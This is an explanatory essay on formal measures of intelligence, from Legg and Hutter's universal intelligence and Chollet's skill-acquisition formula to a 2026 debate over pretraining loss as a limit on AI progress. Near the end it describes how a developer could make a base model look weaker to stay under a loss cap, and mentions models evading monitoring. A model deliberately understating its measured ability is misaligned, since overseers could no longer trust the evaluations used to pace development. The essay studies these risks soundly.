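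Bennett then compared the two criteria on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the result of an addition or multiplication. Bennett gave the program some of the 16 possible strings. It selected two hypotheses that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest, and used each to restore one missing bit in each of the 16 strings. A hypothesis counted as generalising only if it restored all 16 correctly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

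| Examples seen | Addition: weakest | Addition: shortest | Multiplication: weakest | Multiplication: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did better in every row, at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Bennett later describes this as a 110 to 500% improvement, but those ratios are improvements of 10 to 400%. The fivefold ratio comes from two very low rates, 5% and 1%. The results with 14 examples are the most convincing, because their differences are far larger than the margins of error.

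Even so, the experiment doesn't settle which criterion is better in general. Bennett wrote the hypotheses in propositional logic, which joins statements about single bits with "and", "or" and "not". Addition is a short instruction in most programming languages but a long formula in propositional logic, so choosing the shortest hypothesis may have been unlikely to find it. The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and it depends on that assumption as much as Solomonoff's theory depends on its own. If short programs generate most of the tasks an agent meets, the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply.

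There seems to be no published reply to the proof, but Bennett (2024) tries to explain why short hypotheses so often work. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* shows that a hypothesis's length depends on the vocabulary, since with an unlimited vocabulary every hypothesis could be a single symbol. When the vocabulary is limited, a process that favours versatility, such as natural selection, would tend to give short forms to weak constraints. Short hypotheses would then generalise well because they tend to be weak.

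Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, as with Kolmogorov complexity. They usually answer the problem of computation by using an approximation that a computer can run. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that they can't give both answers, because no such approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the full theory. A practical solver has to work in a particular language with a handful of examples, so its designer's choice of language, or of network layers in CompressARC's case, partly determines which rules it will find.

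## Averaging over all environments: the universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed scoring an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight for environments that have shorter programs. They wanted to formalise their definition, drawn from many informal ones, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

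### The formula

The *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
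- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.125. An agent with the opposite results scores about 0.032. To match the first agent's score without the 3-bit environment, an agent would have to earn the full reward in four environments of complexity 5, or 128 of complexity 10.

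The interaction can go on forever, so without a limit on rewards, two very different agents could both collect an infinite total. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, but the choice of $\gamma$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 at every step. The first agent's weighted average is 0.9 for any $\gamma$, while the second's is 0.21 with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.94 with $\gamma = 0.999$. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without such a setting, so they admit only environments whose total reward is at most 1.

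### Why simple environments count more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes fail, but expecting them raises its average score under these weights.

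The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A world with intricate physics is complex, but it is very easy if it gives the agent the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter use small examples to show that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. A random agent does badly almost everywhere. An agent that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation does better, but it fails in an environment that rewards only actions that differ from the previous one, because it doesn't remember its last action. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down and receives a much larger one. An agent must look two steps ahead to see that climbing is better. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below even the agent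 that only records rewards, because it can only play chess.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest on the measure. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning by weighting every environment that fits its history and choosing the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Its top score is not independent evidence for the measure, because AIXI and the measure use the same weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that an agent has the highest possible score exactly when it acts optimally under the chosen weights.

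### Random programs as a test

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, since it requires the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by sampling. They generate programs from random bits, let the agent interact with each program, and average the rewards:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}.$$

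$N$ is the number of sampled programs, and $R_i$ is the agent's total reward in one trial with program $i$. The formula needs no explicit weights because each extra bit in a program's length halves the chance of drawing it. In the example with three environments, 1,024 draws would produce the 3-bit program about 128 times, the 5-bit program about 32 times and the 10-bit program about once. This estimate is the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ).

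Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. They added a ninth that writes a random number. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Because some programs run forever, Legg and Veness discard any that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They also run each program a second time with the signs of its rewards flipped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

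They tested six kinds of agent. In trials of 100,000 steps, the ranking from worst to best was:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action after each observation.
4. Q(λ), a version that passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
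6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

The researchers expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. The length of a trial affects whether a detailed model is worth learning, much as the number of practice playthroughs did in Earthborne Rangers.

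Agreement with expectations is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence in general, because all six agents are simple learners from the same research tradition. Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, considers AIQ the most suitable practical test of its kind, despite known limitations. Later experimenters also used it to test PPO, the algorithm behind the CoinRun agents. With enough training, PPO's best score was comparable to Q-learning's, but after short training the differences were large.

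Most other researchers have used the measure as a definition rather than a test. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, replaces the infinite sum in Legg and Hutter's formula with a finite list of weighted tasks. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (Cope and McBurney, 2021) restricts the sum to environments that require knowledge of a particular subject, as part of a measure of how well an agent understands that subject. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the measure as a conceptual scale, with superintelligence above human-level AI and AIXI at the upper end. Nobody seems to have published an AIQ score for a language model.

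### Rigging the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. Because complexity is in the exponent of the weight, switching between two machines with a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. If another machine gave the three environments complexities of 10, 3 and 5, the agent that is perfect only in the first would score 0.001 and the other agent 0.156, which reverses the ranking.

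Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the effect can be extreme. Suppose a mouse gets the maximum reward forever if its first step is to the left, and nothing otherwise. They show how to build a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. A mouse that starts by stepping left then scores above 0.999, and every other mouse scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. All other programs need only about 10 extra bits on this machine, since $2^{-10}$ is about 0.001, so even a short translator between machines doesn't rule this out.

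One can build such a trap for any agent, including an AIXI defined with a different machine. A related construction can bring the score of any fixed, computable behaviour, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment that runs normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour and gives no reward after any deviation. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can justify a particular machine.

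The obvious reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the problem in 2007, and expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness found that agents ranked much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. But they were testing variants of a single machine, and experimenters who later repeated the checks found that the number of available actions had some effect.

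No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine either. Leike and Hutter describe Müller's attempt to find one by looking for machines that other machines can simulate with short programs. His method needed a stable set of probabilities over all machines, and none exists. We could instead require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but we would still have to choose that machine.

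Legg and Veness point to another remedy, letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. A mouse that had tried both directions in the rigged environment would learn to step left. Practice protects only agents that explore enough, however, and it makes the test a measure of how well they adapt to a particular machine.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) avoids averaging by ranking one agent above another if the first earns more reward in a majority of environments. This still requires an arbitrary choice of which sets of environments count as a majority.

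### A language model as the reference machine

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses a small language model as the reference machine. Because the model already contains human knowledge, a pattern is simple if people can describe it briefly. For example, a language model can continue the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" from the description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", whereas a program for a computer without that knowledge would have to list the countries.

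The difficulty of a question is

$$\min_p \big[c(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau\big],$$

where $t$ is the visible part of the sequence, $p$ is a description from which the model produces the correct continuation, $c(p \mid t)$ is the model's total log loss on that description in bits, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens it processes. This is a version of *Levin complexity*, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of a program. Legg and Hutter had suggested Levin complexity as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

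A model with only 14 billion weights could create questions that much stronger models couldn't answer, because checking a given rule is easier than discovering it. Twelve language models took the test. The harder a question was by this formula, the less often they answered it correctly (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their estimated abilities agreed fairly well with Epoch AI's general capability index (0.76).

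This choice makes the bias easier to justify if we want to test agents for use among people. The measure still isn't objective, since another language model would encode other facts and make other descriptions short. The test is also narrower than universal intelligence, because an agent that never explores could get full marks. It extends Hernández-Orallo's earlier *C-test*, in which people or programs continue letter sequences, and which Legg and Hutter had criticised because the test-taker only observes.

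### Tiny worlds without company

Even with a reasonable machine, the shortest programs dominate an agent's score. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, playing chess perfectly would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score. This is why Deep Blue scores so low, but it also means an agent can neglect almost any particular complex environment and barely lower its score. In the AIQ test, nearly 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness admit that programs with fewer than five symbols aren't very interesting, although they found many 30-symbol programs incomprehensible.

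*AI Evaluation* (2014) connects this problem with the previous one. Giving the smallest environments more weight makes the result depend more on the reference machine, because the machine determines which environments are smallest. Legg and Hutter can reply that an agent can't handle every simple environment with stored answers and little ability, because the set includes many different patterns to learn. A high score also implies reasonable performance in many complex environments, but it doesn't imply competence in any specific one, which is what someone choosing an agent for a job usually needs to know.

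*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. As with Solomonoff's theory, we need a reason to expect simple environments to be the ones that matter. Weighting all environments equally would not help, because the *No Free Lunch* theorem shows that all search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. An average that can rank agents therefore has to favour some environments. Legg and Hutter answer critics who cite this theorem by pointing out that their average isn't uniform.

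A random short program is also very unlikely to contain anything like another agent. *Measuring universal intelligence*, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, proposed a test for any kind of being, and colleagues built prototypes in which people and programs acted in environments with three to nine states. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than simple Q-learning in these environments, and suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Another possible reason is that much of human intelligence is for dealing with other people, and the participants had little use for it in these environments.

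Legg and Hutter's set includes every computable environment that contains other agents, but such environments usually need long programs, so they have almost no influence on the score. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) discusses a remedy, the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, which fills environments with other agents over successive generations so that the agent under test has to deal with others of similar intelligence. Merely adding players isn't enough, because an environment is hardly social if the other players are unresponsive. The drawback is that the score then also depends on the other agents' abilities.

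### Paying for what an agent already knows

Legg and Hutter's measure does not reward reaching a score with little prior knowledge. Leike and Hutter note that a program could come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a huge table, as long as little of the reward comes later. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, and don't care whether an agent that succeeds in an enormous range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

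That is reasonable for the full measure, because an agent with a table that works in almost every environment would be unprepared for very little. It is less reasonable for a practical test with a known reference machine, because a developer could prepare answers for the most common short programs. The score would then reflect the developer's work more than the agent's ability to learn.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He also rejects a universal scale, comparing intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, climb and swim, but would not survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. Chollet concludes that a test must state its *scope* (the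 set of tasks it covers) and that tests of general AI should use tasks relevant to people.

### The structure of Chollet's formula

In Chollet's terms, an intelligent system trains on a task and produces a *skill program*, which then faces new situations from the same task. For each task $T$ in the scope, the tester chooses a sufficient level of skill $\theta_T$ and a value $\omega_T$ for reaching it. The intelligence of the system is

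$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right].$$

The sum covers every course of training $C$ that leads to sufficient skill. $P_C$ is the probability of that course, so a system that often fails to learn the task scores lower. The other three quantities are defined using algorithmic complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program with sufficient skill, and let $K(S \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when given $x$.

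- **Prior knowledge**, $P$, is the share of $S$ that the system's initial state already supplies, $\big(K(S) - K(S \mid \text{initial system})\big)/K(S)$.
- **Experience**, $E$, adds up the relevant new information that the system receives at each training step, again divided by $K(S)$. If it fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, the information counts again.
- **Generalisation difficulty**, $GD$, is the share of $S$ still missing if we have both the initial system and the shortest program that is perfect in training.

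In CoinRun, a short program that is perfect in training might always run to the right. If the coin can be anywhere in the test, the difficulty is the share of a coin-seeking program that we would still have to add. Chollet stresses that the shortest program that fits past data may discard information needed later. For example, suppose the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both points but fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

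To illustrate how the fraction works, suppose three mice always learn a task whose value and skill level are fixed and whose shortest good solution takes 100 bits.

| Mouse | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Needs much of the information repeated | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
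| Starts with nearly the whole solution | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

The third mouse scores lowest because only 5 of the 100 bits were missing at the start, so the task can't be difficult for it. On this task, Legg and Hutter's measure would probably rank it first, because it can earn rewards while the others are still learning.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet offers the formula as a useful definition rather than the only correct one, and acknowledges that it is partly subjective because someone has to choose the scope and the value of each task.

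### Why nobody has computed it

Chollet's formula avoids the sum over infinitely many environments, but it still contains Kolmogorov complexities, so no program can compute it in general. It also depends on the choice of reference machine, especially if the solution is short. For most real tasks, we don't know the shortest good solution. To apply the formula to a large language model, we would also have to find out how much of that solution its billions of weights already encode.

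Chollet calls for a computable approximation. His ARC benchmarks control some of these quantities by design instead of calculating them, using puzzles that should require only core knowledge. Hernández-Orallo objects that the formalism "plays no operative role" in these benchmarks, because people mostly designed the puzzles by hand and calibrated their difficulty on human performance.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the formula by counting moves, which roughly measures experience within the game, but it does not measure prior knowledge. If one model has practised on thousands of similar games and another has seen none, they get the same score for the same number of moves, although the second would score higher under Chollet's formula.

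## Predicting unseen code: the 2026 debate over pretraining loss

Anyone who can read a language model's probabilities can compute its log loss on a file the model has never seen, whereas nobody can compute universal intelligence or Chollet's formula for a real agent. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed this loss as a shared measure of AI progress and published its own figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Other researchers replied within days, mostly about what the loss doesn't measure.

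### Compression before 2026

In 2006, Marcus Hutter, who co-developed the universal intelligence measure, founded the Hutter Prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. The sample has been one billion bytes since 2020. An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, so nobody gains by storing the text in the program. By 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes, or 11% of the original.

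Delétang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much that rule matters. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had trained mainly on text. This compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla also compressed the Wikipedia file to 8.3%, which beats the prize record, although it had probably seen much of that text in training.

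But Chinchilla's weights take up 140 billion bytes, at two bytes each. Counting them raises the compressed size of the Wikipedia file from 8.3% of the original to about 14,000%. The standard program gzip shrinks the same file to 32.3%, so Chinchilla saves 0.24 bytes more than gzip per byte of similar text. Those savings equal the size of the weights after about 580 billion bytes of text.

Huang and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks, without counting the models' weights in the compressed size. They measured compression in bits per character for 31 public models and compared it with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

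### OpenAI's figures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In the second stage, now largely reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems, write code and work as an assistant. *Pretraining loss* is the base model's log loss on held-out text.

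In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, "training a compressor" on a very large amount of data. If so, the best way to follow progress in AI is to track how fast the compressors improve. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on common limits, based on this loss and other measurements, and to commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

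Pretraining loss is attractive partly because it stays useful for longer than a benchmark does. Once the best agents score 98% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the test can hardly rank them. Lorica (2026) remarks in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

OpenAI computed the loss on a fixed set of files from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. The Japanese news site oaoage gives some of the values in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026): about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The chart's label is "log-perplexity", and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it uses the natural logarithm. The unit is therefore the *nat* per token, and dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits:

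$$\frac{0.904}{0.693} \approx 1.304, \qquad \frac{0.876}{0.693} \approx 1.264.$$

Arithmetic coding would compress a million tokens of this code to about 163,000 bytes using GPT-4o's predictions and 158,000 using GPT-4.5's. That is 3% fewer bytes, and the percentage difference in loss is the same whichever base of logarithm is used. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the loss, which gives about 2.47 for GPT-4o and 2.40 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o's predictions were therefore on average as uncertain as a choice among about two and a half equally likely tokens.

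Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the second stage of training and from models that reason before they answer. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and an unreleased internal model's is lower still.

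### Seven times faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out the internal one. At these rates, the loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three years before the change and 0.12 in the nine months after it.

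The factor of seven is uncertain because there are so few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Even a factor of four would be surprising, because standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown, with each further reduction in loss taking a larger increase in computing power than the last.

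One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI fixed the problems that had kept it from scaling up its pretraining for about two years, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it had been unable to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for these steps, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

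gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the factor of seven compares a stall with a recovery, and the average over the whole period says more about the underlying pace. By METR's slopes that average is roughly 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate. The two explanations also make different predictions. A backlog runs out, so the curve should soon flatten, whereas a speed-up caused by AI should continue or grow.

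Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4, gives some support to both accounts. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account, which implies that a company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on. But OpenAI's history does not easily explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster.

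The break could also be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A small set is less of a problem for comparisons between models than for a single model's loss, because an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. The comparison would still be skewed if the files happened to suit the newer models. For instance, developers have recently put more code into training, so losses on code may have fallen faster than losses on other text.

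### Why the capability indices show no break

Techkoll reports no change of trend at that time in two broad measures of ability, METR's own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. If base models had suddenly improved so fast, we might expect the finished models to have done so too.

In a December 5 note, three METR researchers proposed an explanation. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Its success depends on how good each token is and on how well it uses many tokens together, for example to check its work and try another approach. Pretraining loss partly reflects the quality of each token, but models can get better at using tokens together while their base models hardly change. The researchers think the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI.

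Suppose that in 2025 better use of tokens added 12 points to an index and better base models added 2, and that in 2026 the figures were 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the pretraining loss would show a dramatic break.

Earlier data fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived, along with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Progress did not speed up on an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so models have less opportunity to benefit from the new training.

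The explanation's weak point is that it requires a coincidence in which gains from using tokens well slowed by about as much as gains from pretraining grew. Otherwise, the indices would have turned upwards. METR's researchers offer the explanation only as a possibility, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A tester could check it by making OpenAI's models answer the benchmark questions with a small, fixed number of tokens. If the explanation is right, the results should show a break in the trend in 2026.

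### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve together with a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage reproduces Kaplan's examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

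| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and comes third. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

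Despite these examples, loss may still rank models well when their later training is similar, which would fit the nearly straight line that Huang and colleagues found. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came without the heavy reinforcement learning of the o-series, and the one with the lower loss scored higher. GPT-4o and o1 presumably share a base model, in which case their losses had to be equal.

But the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.12 fall in loss since February would have added over 40 points. Epoch AI's own index, which appears to use a similar scale, shows a trend of only 16.6 points a year for the best models.

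The second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing the training mix or the format of the evaluation. The third is that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to increase a model's abilities. Lorica also reports, from the same reply, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan instead proposes tracking several things, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share such data with OpenAI and others.

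### How much models improve at a fixed loss

The argument about reinforcement learning needs a number. If loss stopped falling, how fast would finished models still improve? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models with public weights. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and their sizes ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov computed each base model's loss on text and code from after the training data of all the models ended, then fitted the equation

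$$\text{ECI} = a - b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}.$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52% of the total yearly gain of the best open models of the period, which was 13.3 points. Allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, the share lies between 35% and 75%.

If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov considers that assumption far from certain. Developers in the sample could also improve their base models. Under a cap, they would move money and staff into the second stage of training, so $c$ would probably rise. The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, so we can't attribute the whole 6.9 points to reinforcement learning.

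Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the index, so we can still learn a good deal from pretraining loss about models that have gone through reinforcement learning, if we also know when they were released. Ivanov repeated the calculation with losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses agreed closely and gave similar results. At least for open models, this weakens the objection that OpenAI tested only on code.

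### Why losses from two companies don't compare

Kaplan and Pachocki each report losses on their own company's code, so we can't tell from the two curves whose base models predict better. One reason is that the companies may use different *tokenisers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models each need 325 bits to encode the same 1,000-character file, but one tokeniser cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model's loss is 1.3 bits per token and the second's is 1.625, although they predict the file equally well.

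| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the whole file | 325 | 325 |
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Bits per token | 1.30 | 1.625 |
| Nats per token | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Bits per character | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The models predict equally well, but their losses per token differ by more than OpenAI's curve has fallen since GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, as Huang and colleagues did, removes the difference. Ivanov also adjusted the losses for the tokeniser.

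Tokenisers can also distort comparisons between models from the same company. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the curve would understate progress between the two models. But the change dates from 2024, so it can't have produced the break in 2026.

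The choice of files affects the loss as much as the tokeniser does. Routine configuration files are easier to predict than new research code. A model might average 0.2 bits per character on one company's files and 0.4 on another's without being any better at the first kind of work.

Kaplan accepts that the companies' loss levels can't be compared and compares only the slopes, but even this isn't quite safe. If a third of the tokens in one company's files are random identifiers that no model could predict, better models improve only on the other two thirds, and the slope is a third less steep than it would be without them. Comparing each company's recent slope with its own earlier one is safer, because the unpredictable tokens reduce both.

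Every set of files also has a floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody knows its value, and Pachocki lists this among the measure's problems. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 nats on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.7, but only an eighth if it were 0.1.

A neutral organisation could solve most of these problems by measuring every company's base models, in bits per character, on the same secret set of files. It would need access to the base models, which companies guard closely, and new files whenever the old ones leaked.

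### From score to limit

Entrants in a contest like the Hutter Prize gain by lowering their loss. A limit on how low loss may go gives a company that wants to keep training the opposite incentive, to make its base model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

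An inspector would notice an infinite loss, but a company could raise its model's loss by a smaller, less noticeable amount. If a token occurs once in every 10,000 and the company trains its base model to give that token a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the average loss rises by 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 bits per token, or 0.07 nats. At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide about five months of progress, and the model would remain almost as useful.

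Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing development. Because a limit is based on a concrete measurement, they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe.

It is also hard to know where to set a limit, because a model's loss doesn't indicate which specific abilities it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. On some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, so performance can improve suddenly even when loss falls smoothly.

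### What the loss leaves out about agents

OpenAI's test scores a base model on code written by other people or programs. The model predicts each token from the true file up to that point. If it would have written line 40 wrongly, its loss increases, but it still predicts line 41 from the correct line 40. An agent writing the same program has to continue from its own line 40. It may have to notice that something is wrong, find the line and repair it, and a model can have an excellent loss without being able to do any of this. As with the taxi routes, the average loss also gives little weight to situations that are rare in the data but become common once the model acts.

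The loss also gives more weight to tokens that are harder to predict, whether or not they matter more. Suppose a programmer writes a comment and then a comparison that could be "less than" or "less than or equal to". The comment might add 60 bits to the loss, because it could be phrased in many ways. The comparison adds 1 bit if the model gives both options equal probability. A model that gets 10% better at predicting comments therefore lowers its loss by 6 bits, six times as much as it would by learning which comparison is right. Yet an agent that gets the comparison wrong writes a buggy program, even if it predicts comments well.

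Measuring the finished agent's loss on the same files wouldn't solve the problem. After reinforcement learning, a model's probabilities describe what it will write rather than what the author of a file probably wrote. An agent that has settled on one reliable way of handling errors would give every other way a low probability, so its loss on other people's code could rise as its own code improved.

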